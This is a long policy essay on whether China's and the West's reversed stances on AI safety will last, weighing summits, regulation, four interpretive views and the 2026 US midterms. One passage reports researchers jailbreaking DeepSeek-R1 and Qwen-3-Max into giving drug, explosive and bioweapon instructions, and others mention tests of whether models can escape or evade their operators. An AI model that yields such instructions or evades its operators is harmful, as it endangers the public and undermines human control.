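# Will the China–West reversal on AI safety last? The signals that would show it

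## What is said to have reversed, and how to read a signal

In 2023 the dangers of frontier models, the AI systems at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, became a subject of summit diplomacy. These dangers, called frontier risks, are large-scale harms: help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks, or loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its operators can no longer correct or stop. The United States and Britain led the early diplomacy, and outsiders were unsure whether China shared the concern. After 2024 the United States and Britain played the subject down while China spoke of it more, and some observers concluded that the two sides had reversed positions.

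It is harder to tell whether the reversal will last than whether it happened. A lasting reversal would probably survive a change of government, a change in who leads in AI, and an economic downturn. Nobody can observe that directly in advance, but people can observe signals, which are public events or data that are either more likely or less likely if the reversal will last than if it won't.

### From Bletchley to the rival plans of July 2025

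Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The hosts capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France’s AI Action Summit* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the summit series was meant to strengthen the science of frontier risk, give companies a place to present their safety frameworks, and build cooperation on risks that cross borders. China sent a vice minister to Bletchley and signed the summit's declaration. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the developer Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign a set of safety pledges alongside Western firms, according to Sheehan (2024) in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing*.

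The reversal came in January 2025. On the 20th, within hours of taking office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's main AI safety policy. The next day, the Chinese vice-premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI was like a car on a fast highway, which nobody should drive without control of the brakes. The state-run China Daily reported the remark in *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance* (Cao, 2025).

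Three weeks later France hosted the third meeting in the series, which it had renamed the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about opportunity. He said the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). Vance's four points concerned American leadership, the harm done by excessive regulation, ideological bias and jobs (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the closing declaration, including China but not the United States or Britain.

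The contrast in who signed is weaker evidence than it looks. Ó hÉigeartaigh judged that the draft statement mentioned the aims of Bletchley only in passing, so signing it committed a government to almost nothing on frontier risk. The US and UK also refused for different reasons. The Americans reportedly disliked the text's multilateralism and its language on inclusion and the environment, while a British spokesperson complained that it did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. The change of subject also began with the French hosts, not in Washington. They left company safety frameworks and emerging security threats off the programme, so participants presented them in hotels around the city. Vance also said that safety concerns do not all "go out the window". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) records this qualification, but most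 retellings leave it out.

The change of tone was still real. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), the philosopher Rob Reich described a shift from risk towards opportunity and national self-interest, which he attributed to French ambition, the open-source movement and the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A participant who writes the newsletter Geopolitechs reported that Vance's attack on European regulation shocked some Chinese attendees, who had assumed that America and Europe agreed on AI safety. Within days of the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Chinese research bodies had announced the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at the Paris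 summit, which they describe as their counterpart to such institutes.

The United States and China then issued national AI plans three days apart, and contrary to the plans' reputations, the American one was more specific on frontier risk. America's AI Action Plan, dated 23 July 2025, opens with the removal of "red tape" and has a heading on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Near its end, it calls for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for the help they could give with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons (*2025 AI Action Plan*, in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents, 2025). It also recommends research into why models produce the outputs they do and how to control them. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, put the section on evaluations at the top of a list of things to welcome. China's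 plan of 26 July calls for global solidarity, with the United Nations as the main channel. One of its thirteen points deals chiefly with safety, and most of the others concern development (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, 2025). The safety point calls for risk assessment, a testing system and emergency response, but mentions neither biological weapons nor loss of control.

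Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, made the Chinese half of the case for a reversal in an August 2025 op-ed, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* He cited a Politburo study session at which Xi Jinping warned of "unprecedented" risks, a national emergency plan that lists AI safety beside pandemics, mandatory assessments before generative AI products launch, and the removal of more than 3,500 non-compliant products from the market. A 2026 student essay from China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, made the full claim. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI while China endorsed multilateral oversight, which the essay called "a reversal of the roles" of two years before.

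### The two meanings of anquan

Several items on Tse's list depend on the translation of one word. *Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Sheehan explains that in Chinese policy texts it can refer to the extreme risks discussed at Bletchley, to the cybersecurity of AI models, or to the control of politically sensitive content, so some translators write "safety/security". When a Chinese regulator removes thousands of products on grounds of *anquan*, the products may only have broken rules on registration or speech, but an English reader may think the regulator was worried about dangerous capabilities.

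The sceptical case rests on what Chinese regulators ask developers to test. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined standards released in March 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it every month, and guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. One set of sample questions, marketed as a supplement to the standard, checks whether a model treats Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity. Ten of the seventeen companies that had signed a Chinese "AI safety" pledge the previous December contributed to these standards, so it is risky to read the pledge as a promise about catastrophic risks. The researcher also asked three approved chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two named no programme and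 gave a template answer about the government's good work.

That experiment shows that political filtering works, but not whether Chinese officials also care about frontier risk. There is decent evidence that some do. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. Sheehan used the context to judge which sense of the word was meant. The call appeared in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, while online content had a separate section. On that reading, the leadership had in mind something like an industrial disaster. Later commentaries were mixed. An official explainer discussed jobs and privacy, while an article in the *People's Daily* called for research on "frontier safety technology".

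Both senses were still in use in September 2026. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) describes an essay by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, that lists six kinds of AI risk. It begins with political security, including forged videos of senior leaders that might set off unrest. But the internet regulator's newest governance framework recognises loss of control. Lee thinks Americans debate safety against speed, while the Chinese debate control against speed. Lee also asks whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control" over AI.

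Official emphasis may be moving from one sense to the other. According to Concordia AI's annual report, as cited in a Jewish World Review column, official concern has shifted from what systems can say to what they can do, and the monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Both claims are plausible, but they don't independently support Tse's op-ed, because Tse runs Concordia AI.

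The ambiguity also affects the Western side of the comparison. The China Focus essay treats the renaming of the institutes as a change of substance, arguing that "safety" implies a shared vulnerability and "security" an advantage to be won. But a Chinese translator would ordinarily use *anquan* in both the old and new names of the British institute, so part of the contrast exists only in English.

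### Words, law and practice

Much of the disagreement about the reversal comes from people looking at different things: official statements and plans, law, or practice. Leaders' statements and official plans can change in a day. Law changes more slowly. Here it means only binding legal duties with a named regulator and a penalty, so frameworks, recommended standards and pledges do not count. Practice is what developers test, publish or hold back when they release a model.

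The reversal shows most clearly in words. Ding at Davos and Vance in Paris make as sharp a pair as anyone could ask for.

The evidence for a reversal is much weaker in law. China's first AI rules, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, date from before ChatGPT. They already required safety/security evaluations, but to stop politically sensitive or otherwise unlawful content, so they cannot show that China turned towards frontier risk after 2024. In the US, the federal retreat did not stop California from passing SB 53, which obliges large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses SB 53 as the standard for Beijing to meet. It argues that American leaders will discount Premier Li Qiang's speeches while every frontier developer in China has worse safety and transparency practices than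 Elon Musk's company xAI, but that binding Chinese rules at least as strong as SB 53 would be harder to dismiss.

There is little sign that the two sides ever changed places in their safety practices. Sheehan noted in 2024 that China's leading AI companies published little safety work, unlike their American counterparts. In a passage on Chinese companies, Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, of which 3.6%, about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. The column then describes a change in autumn 2026, when Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. Published reports are an imperfect measure because a company can test its models without publishing the results, as DeepSeek reportedly does,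 according to Lee.

The levels can also move in opposite directions within one country. In September, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that American officials were discussing guardrails with China while Trump rejected them in public. The speeches alone would have suggested that the American position was hardening, even as the talks suggested it was softening.

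### How the contrast could end

The reversal is a difference between two sides, and a difference can close from either end.

The West could return to prioritizing AI safety. There were signs of this in the United States by August 2026, when incidents of AI systems hacking into computer networks had prompted companies, employees and policymakers to discuss stronger safeguards and even a slowdown. Business Report's *The US and China diverge on how best to manage AI’s growing risks*, a digest of New York Times reporting, contrasts this with a Chinese view of AI as a manageable technology whose benefits outweigh its risks.

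China could drop the subject of AI safety. It has a clear motive to put development first, since Chinese policy advisers have long repeated a party phrase that roughly means failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. When American AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". A government can oppose a slowdown and still want tests and safeguards, so the remark falls well short of a retreat, but it does show that Beijing leans towards development when it conflicts with safety.

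Both sides could also move in the same direction. If each adopts stronger safeguards and they end up with roughly similar ones, the contrast disappears. Thorbecke sees something like this among companies, with Chinese developers publishing more and American ones under pressure from employees who think some unreleased models are too dangerous to launch. Both sides could also weaken their safeguards, with each government citing the other's haste as a reason for its own.

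The reversal would end if the West returned to safety, even without any Chinese retreat, or if both sides moved towards stronger safeguards. Its end therefore need not be bad news for anyone worried about frontier risk. Even strong evidence of Chinese sincerity cannot establish that the reversal will last, because that depends equally on American and British politics. Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly argues that the most consequential decisions will be made within the two countries, guided by national and political self-interest.

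### What makes a signal informative

China's signature at Bletchley shows that an important event can be poor evidence of a government's motives. *AI Safety Summit Puts U.S.-China Relations in the Spotlight* (Henshall, 2023) treated China's involvement as significant, and diplomatically it was. But the declaration imposed no new requirements, and Chinese officials had long feared exclusion from international rule-making. A government that worried about frontier risk would have signed, but as Sheehan pointed out at the time of the 2024 policy shift, so would one that only wanted a say in the rules.

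An informative signal usually costs something. A rule that delays a national champion's flagship model has a price, and officials who do not care about the risk have little reason to pay it. It also helps if the step is hard to undo, because durability is the very thing in question; Executive Order 14110 lasted only until the next president's first day. Both features matter because they pull apart the probabilities of seeing the event under the two hypotheses. The ratio of those probabilities, the likelihood ratio, measures how far the event should move a reader's opinion:

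odds after the event = odds before the event × likelihood ratio

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reader starts at even odds, a 50% chance that the reversal is durable. A Chinese leader then gives a speech on AI safety. Such speeches are common, so the reader puts the chance of one at 0.9 if the reversal is durable and 0.8 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, so the odds go from 1 to 1.125, a probability of about 53%. Suppose instead that China makes a test for dangerous capabilities legally binding. The reader puts the chance of that at 0.4 if the reversal is durable and 0.1 if it is not. The ratio is 4, so the probability rises from 50% to 80%.

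| Illustrative event | Chance if durable | Chance if not | Belief if it happens | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech on AI safety | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
| Binding test for dangerous capabilities | 0.4 | 0.1 | 80% | 40% |

The last column shows that silence from leaders who normally speak would be stronger evidence against durability than the lack of a binding test. The chance of silence is 0.1 if the reversal lasts and 0.2 if it doesn't. Routine statements are much weaker evidence, because leaders would probably make them in either case.

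Signals that are easy to send, such as speeches, add up to less than they seem to. Ten speeches, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would raise even odds to about 76% if each were independent evidence, but the same leadership approves them all and the tenth mostly repeats the first. An unusual speech deserves more weight, such as Xi's first in-person speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, in July 2026. Rebecca Arcesati noted in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that outsiders had seen only summaries of his fullest earlier remarks on AI. Even then, the useful question is whether concrete commitments follow, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) asked before the previous year's conference.

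The figures in such a calculation are judgements, and they depend partly on what *anquan* means. A reader who suspects that Beijing would impose binding tests anyway, to keep control of the technology, might put the second probability at 0.3 rather than 0.1. The same event would then raise even odds only to 57%. A test of political content would barely change them. If Washington rather than Beijing imposed binding tests, that would count against a lasting reversal, because the West would be narrowing the gap.

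It is safest to define a signal in advance. In August 2024, Sheehan said that a stronger signal than more talk would be a Chinese institution playing a role like that of the British and American safety institutes, whose core work was testing frontier models. CnAISDA appeared six months later. Geopolitechs found it to be a loose network with no secretariat or executive body, unlikely to test models in the short term. Despite its name, CnAISDA was not the signal Sheehan had described, because it did not play that role.

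## Four views on whether the reversal will last

CnAISDA can look like the start of a serious safety regime or like a diplomatic front, depending on what one thinks drives the Chinese government. Some specialists think China's concern with AI safety will last because it serves the Communist Party's interest in control. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, think that concern rises and falls with Beijing's confidence. Sceptics say Chinese "safety" was always mostly political control, so little ever reversed. Sheehan has since argued that each government will deal with AI risk for its own domestic reasons, which would make the contrast between them largely a by-product of those reasons.

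Sheehan helped to develop two of these four accounts, and Singer co-wrote both the cyclical one and a leading sceptical article, so the accounts do not represent rival camps. All four may be partly right, but they lead to different expectations of what will happen next.

### Control as a lasting interest

In an August 2025 op-ed, Brian Tse disputed an argument he considers common in American policy circles: China doesn't care about AI safety, so America can't risk caring about it either. He wrote that Chinese leaders see safety as a prerequisite for speed, which was the point of Ding Xuexiang's remark about brakes. He also cited two measures of effort, though neither measures what the documents contain. China had issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined, and the number of Chinese technical papers on frontier safety had more than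 doubled in a year.

The argument from motive is stronger. Thorbecke, who calls herself a sceptic about US–China talks, points out that a party obsessed with control has little incentive to let autonomous machines operate unchecked if they might threaten its power. That motive would outlast any particular leader or plan. It would also remain if China took the lead in AI, because the Party has at least as much to fear from a Chinese model that escapes its operators' control as from an American one.

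China also has the regulators to act on this motive. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes how Chinese officials spent four years building a system of compulsory registration and testing, with technical standards written by experts from companies, universities and government. They built it to control information online, but more recently they have used the same tools to require labels on AI-generated content, restrict companion chatbots, and start on safeguards for AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. A regulator that already tests models before release can add a new risk to its tests without waiting for the law that a country without such a regulator would have to pass first.

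Paul Triolo, of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, thinks the debate inside China over whether frontier AI needs dedicated safety institutions has "largely been settled". His account appears in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of separate accounts of the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, where a leading safety researcher joked that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". Triolo says foreigners spent two years looking for a Chinese copy of the British institute and overlooked the network that Beijing was assembling. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the technical tests, while groups in Beijing work out which risks to test for. Triolo does not see the lack of a single institute as neglect, because China also governs semiconductors and biotechnology through overlapping bodies. He admits, however,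 that there is little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can legally demand to see another developer's model before release.

The reversal will last only if the West also continues to pay less attention to AI risk, and that shift went well beyond Donald Trump. An analysis in Lawfare examined a statement on AI and prosperity by the leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies. The leaders worried about power grids and about people losing out from technological change, but they mentioned neither deepfake fraud nor AI-assisted biological threats. The analysis treats the omission as part of a broader shift, which would mean that a new American president could not restore the Bletchley agenda alone.

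Events in 2026 cast doubt on this account. In June and July, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said safety might require slower development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown. China's foreign ministry responded with its remark about fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War script". Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cited Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. If American executives are now warning about AI safety and Beijing is dismissing the warnings, part of the reversal has been undone barely a year after Tse's op-ed.

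In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) answer the Chinese half of this objection well. The summer's statements drew some press coverage in China but no official response. Amodei's essay did draw one, because it also called for tighter chip export controls and a crackdown on "distillation", the training of one company's model on the outputs of another's. The official replies focused on the passages about China and barely addressed slowing down. Among Chinese technologists and policy experts, they found doubts about Amodei's motives and the feasibility of a slowdown, but no general rejection of the idea. In conversation, some influential policy experts expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in slowing down.

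The comparison between summer and September is imperfect, because Amodei's essay may have drawn a response simply by being more detailed, and outsiders can't check private conversations. The part of the objection about the West is harder to answer, because American concern could turn into policy even if China's position stays steady.

### A cycle of confidence and growth

Singer and Sheehan set out a different pattern in a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. When Chinese leaders feel technologically vulnerable, they treat technology as a source of growth and are lenient with companies, but they reassert control when they feel strong. The state of the economy and confidence in Chinese technology therefore matter most. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four eras.

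The period they call the Go-Go Era lasted from 2017 to early 2020. A national plan set the goal of world leadership in AI by 2030, and the Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the effort. The economy grew around 6.5% a year. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity investment in AI jumped from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, while American start-ups received 38% that year. Officials believed China was still catching up, so they put development before regulation. Towards the end, they began to worry that recommendation algorithms and deepfakes might weaken the Party's hold over information.

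The Crackdown Era followed, from 2020 to late 2022. Growth fell to 2.3% in 2020, during the first lockdowns, and rebounded to 8.4% in 2021. Chinese companies dominated the world facial-recognition market, and many in the Party believed that China had caught up with the United States in key areas of AI. Companies looked able to bear tighter regulation. The authorities stopped the payments company Ant Group's stock-market listing at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi straight after it listed in America. The Cyberspace Administration became the main AI regulator. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, from March 2022, required transparency, gave users some control over personalisation and told platforms to promote "positive energy". Its deepfake rules, from January 2023, added requirements for labels and real-name registration. Regulators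 could not enforce the vaguest provisions, but they kept the algorithm registry and later adapted it for generative AI.

The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended this confidence and began the Catch-Up Era. China's economy grew 3.1% that year, the second-lowest rate in at least forty years. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the number. New American controls on advanced chips seemed to threaten the whole industry. The Cyberspace Administration at first regulated as it had before. In April 2023 it drafted rules that would have made developers ensure "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible. Chinese scholars objected in articles and at roundtables, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version, issued in July, was softer. The National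 Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, was the second of seven agencies to sign it, and in Chinese government the order of signatures indicates rank. Beijing also put off a comprehensive AI law.

The present Crossroads Era began in early 2025 with DeepSeek's R1 model. The model restored the leadership's confidence, but the economy stayed weak, and venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter from a year earlier. New controls still appeared. In March regulators adopted rules on labelling AI-generated content. Provincial officials reportedly began screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders, and some of the company's staff reportedly gave up their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets.

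Singer and Sheehan find this era hard to predict because confidence gives Beijing a reason to tighten control while the weak economy gives it a reason to hold back. They write that this is the first time since 2017 that the two factors have moved in opposite directions. But their own account of the Go-Go Era suggests an earlier case, when growth was healthy, officials thought China was behind in technology, and they regulated lightly. If that case counts, technological confidence mattered more than growth, and we should expect tighter control now, though a single case is weak evidence.

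Singer and Sheehan's cycle suggests that Beijing would become stricter if China drew level with America, contrary to the common worry that it talks about safety only while it is behind and would stop once it led. The July 2026 press reports that Beijing was considering export limits on its best models would fit this pattern. But stricter controls need not address frontier risk. Screening investors and holding passports protects secrets, and labels protect the information environment. A confident government could do much of this without testing whether a model helps with biological weapons.

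Kristy Loke, another contributor to the collection by Graylin and colleagues, argues that Beijing has pursued governance and development together since 2023 rather than swinging between them. The generative AI rules came with instructions for regulators to issue timely, narrow prohibitions and avoid deterring good-faith innovation, and strong Chinese models emerged under those rules. Four eras in eight years are also little evidence of a pattern, and their boundaries were drawn in hindsight, which makes it easy to match each rule to a policy mood.

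The best reply is the change in the generative AI rules between April and July 2023. The same agency wrote both versions, but in those three months companies and scholars won concessions from a government that badly needed growth. They probably would not have succeeded in 2021. Still, Loke's point limits the theory. Beijing kept its registry and testing requirements even in the lenient years, so a downturn would probably weaken Chinese safety rules without abolishing them.

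### Little to reverse

The sceptics doubt that China ever took up the position the West left. Alex Colville of the China Media Project first cites the March 2025 standards, which include a bank of politically loaded test questions. He adds that developers must file any model with the Cyberspace Administration before legally launching it in China, and that this agency sits directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department. If he is right, stricter enforcement would mainly make chatbots more politically obedient.

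In late 2025 Colville described how the China Media Project had got round Chinese models' safeguards with a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. After about five minutes' effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max both gave instructions for making drugs, explosives and a biological weapon. OpenAI had long since closed the loophole, and it terminated the researchers' accounts after a single attempt. The test was informal and covered few models, but DeepSeek reported in its own technical papers that its failure rate was up to three times that of comparable systems.

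Colville argues that China, despite its many AI rules, would do worse than a country with few because its leaders value AI above all as a way to raise the country's standing. The government wants AI to reach 70% of society and the economy within two years, and provincial officials have often ignored environmental and safety rules to meet central government targets. Open-source AI has been a national strategy since 2021, so Beijing would find it difficult to restrict the release of open-weight models, even though their safeguards are especially hard to maintain. According to an official commentary, one purpose of a new safety framework was to win foreign trust so that Chinese AI could expand abroad. Colville expects China to put its own interests first when national strategy and safety conflict.

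Singer, with Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, reached a milder conclusion in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* They called frontier safety "a secondary priority to AI development and economic growth". None of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul pledges had fulfilled them, and DeepSeek was missing from a second round of domestic pledges in July 2025. CnAISDA had no budget or dedicated staff and mainly represented China abroad. But they were encouraged by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had published a plan for managing frontier risks and tested models with the British institute's own software. They said stronger evidence would be companies keeping their pledges and a domestic role for CnAISDA.

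A year later Alvin Wang Graylin found much the same priorities. Contacts close to the regulators told him that in practice "safety" meant security and control of information. Developers treated it as a matter of compliance, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Triolo attended the same Shanghai conference, and his account appears in the same collection, yet he describes a maturing safety community. The likeliest explanation is that they listened to different people, since Triolo's evidence comes mostly from institutes that evaluate models and Graylin's mostly from the companies that release them. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, quotes Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, who gives a possible reason for the companies' attitude. He says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can piggyback on American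 work on alignment and security.

The best evidence against the sceptics dates from autumn 2026. Besides Tencent's long safety report, Thorbecke notes that DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, and that the developer Moonshot decided to reduce the hacking ability of its newest model. Neither step has anything to do with Taiwan or socialist values. A sceptic can reply that these steps were voluntary, recent and commercially useful. Chinese laboratories increasingly depend on foreign customers, and their leaders had told Graylin that Alibaba kept some models more closed for business reasons. That is fair, but commercial motives can also last, and safety tests still count when they are done to reassure foreign buyers.

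### Safety in parallel

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Sheehan then asked what two rivals could get out of it. He thinks a binding agreement with real force is probably out of reach for now, but that each country could still reduce the risks on its own because it believes its own security requires it, whatever the other does. He calls this "AI safety in parallel".

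The talks would have two uses. One is to make systems safer in both countries, for instance by sharing ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its operators. Sharing these tests is risky because a test for a dangerous ability can help someone build it. Sheehan favors sharing techniques that improve safety far more than they improve capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it.

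The other use of talks is to let each side see what the other is doing. American officials could not simply trust a Chinese assurance, but over a long technical conversation they could usually tell whether their counterparts had thought seriously about a risk. Sheehan argues that talks can build confidence in the other side's understanding but not in its intentions. He would also keep chip controls out of the bargaining, because a government that adopts safeguards as a half-hearted concession will not keep working on a problem that changes with every generation of models.

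If Sheehan is right, neither government's policy depends on how it differs from the other's. American policy would follow elections, accidents and lobbying, while Chinese policy would follow the Party's fears and the economy. The two could diverge for years and then move in the same direction after a danger that frightened both governments. But the same accident might alarm Washington sooner than Beijing. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans fit each new incident into a story about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at every kind of task, and ask whether it is close. China's leaders see AI more as a tool for improving many industries and have not settled on a similar view.

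Others hold a similar view. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, sees the two countries beginning to converge on the importance of AI safety. In ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said a formal agreement might be nearly impossible but was also unnecessary, since Trump and Xi only needed to create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

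The phrase "whatever the other does" is the problem, because each government watches the other closely. Trump has argued that regulation could let China overtake America, and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge. Triolo and Sacks, in Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026), discussed a feedback loop in which treating AI as a security contest deprives safety advocates on both sides of resources. Sheehan himself accepts that the two countries are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would gain if both cooperated.

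The disagreement is about whether a safeguard's benefit at home outweighs the ground a country could lose to its rival by adopting it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safeguard is worth 3 to each country that adopts it because it prevents accidents there. If only one country adopts it, that country loses some ground and its rival gains the same amount. If that ground is worth 2, each country does better by adopting the safeguard, whatever its rival does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the rival adopts it too, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival does not. If the ground is worth 5, each country does better by refusing, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival adopts the safeguard and 0 instead of −2 if the rival does not. Both countries then refuse and get 0, although each would have got 3 if both had adopted the safeguard.

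Parallel action therefore suits measures that take little time, such as testing a finished model for dangerous abilities, but a long slowdown would need an agreement. Sheehan's best reply is that leaders overestimate, out of fear, how much ground they would lose. Those who know nothing of the other side's safeguards assume that it has none, so each week of delay looks disastrous to them. He also doubts that the first country to build superintelligence would gain permanent dominance, the belief that makes falling behind seem so dangerous. Better information could make more safeguards worth adopting alone, but not those whose drawbacks really do outweigh their benefits. Sheehan concedes that his approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

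### What each view would lead one to expect

None of these writers made forecasts for all six signals, so most entries in the table below extend their arguments. The cyclical and sceptical accounts are mainly about China and offer little on American elections. Binding rules in China are the best signal for distinguishing the four views, provided one checks which risks the rules cover. A compulsory test for dangerous capabilities would be evidence against the sceptical view, while a stricter political test would support it.

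| Signal | Control as a lasting interest | Cycle of confidence and growth | Little to reverse | Safety in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US elections and Congress | No strong federal law on frontier risk, whichever party wins | No clear expectation | No clear expectation | Congress acts after accidents or public pressure at home, without waiting for China |
| The White House | Speed stays ahead of safety, even after accidents | Matters mainly where chip controls dent Beijing's confidence | American developers test more than Chinese ones, whatever the president says | Policy shifts with domestic politics and accidents |
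| India summit and later leaders' meetings | China keeps pressing the subject and Washington keeps its distance | China's tone follows its confidence | Warm Chinese words without costly commitments | Talks and shared information, but no binding deal |
| Chinese binding rules and testing | Compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities, which survive a downturn | Stricter rules when confidence and growth are high, delay when they fall | New rules mostly on content and political security | Tests for dangers that Beijing itself fears, on its own timetable |
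| Funding of safety institutes | Chinese bodies gain money and legal powers while Western ones stagnate | Chinese bodies gain powers in confident periods and stall in weak ones | Chinese bodies stay focused on foreign audiences | Both governments pay for testing as a matter of national security |
| China's stance as its models near the frontier | Little change, even if China takes the lead | Tighter control, unless a weak economy prevents it | Growth and open-weight releases win when they conflict with safety | More safeguards as Chinese models become dangerous to China itself |

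## US elections and Congress

Trump's retreat from AI safety could be as short-lived as the Biden order he revoked. In the midterms of 3 November 2026, the first national elections since that retreat, Democrats won both chambers of Congress from the Republicans, who had controlled both chambers and the White House since January 2025. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and Trump can veto its bills for the last two years of his term.

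The signal here is whether Congress passes a binding rule on frontier models, and whether that rule includes pre-release testing, since an election result alone does not bind developers. As of early December 2026, there is no such federal law, but the chance of one has risen.

### The new Congress

By 4 December Democrats had won 260 of the 435 House seats, according to *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026). No party has won more seats since the Democrats took 267 in 1990. Runoffs in Louisiana on 12 December will decide the last two seats, so the Democrats' final total will be between 260 and 262. *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026) lists the runoff candidates.

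The Senate figures date from election night and the following morning. Republicans held a 53–47 majority before the vote. By 1:33 a.m. Democrats had 53 seats, counting two independents, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026). They had won in Texas for the first time since 1988 and in Kansas for the first time since 1932. Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026) cites an Associated Press count of at least seven Republican seats flipped, which would give Democrats at least 54 if they lost none of their own. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer, a publication on AI policy, thought that morning that the total might reach 56 (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026).

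### What voters were angry about

Commentators disagree about how much AI affected the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks opposition to the data centers that train and run AI models helped shape key races. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* also attributes the result partly to voters' anxiety about AI. But Hashim wrote that this was not "the AI election", because AI seems to have decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also found that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign.

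The technology writer Casey Newton took a middle position, summarised in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). He thought voters had punished Republicans over high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, and that the administration's embrace of the AI industry had added to their anger. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated the governor after calling for an immediate moratorium on new data centers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat a senator he had called "the face of data centers". These races show that the issue could help a candidate, but Democrats won in so many unlikely places that a national cause such as prices probably explains most of their gains. An exit poll asking voters to rank AI against prices and the war would be better evidence than any of these interpretations.

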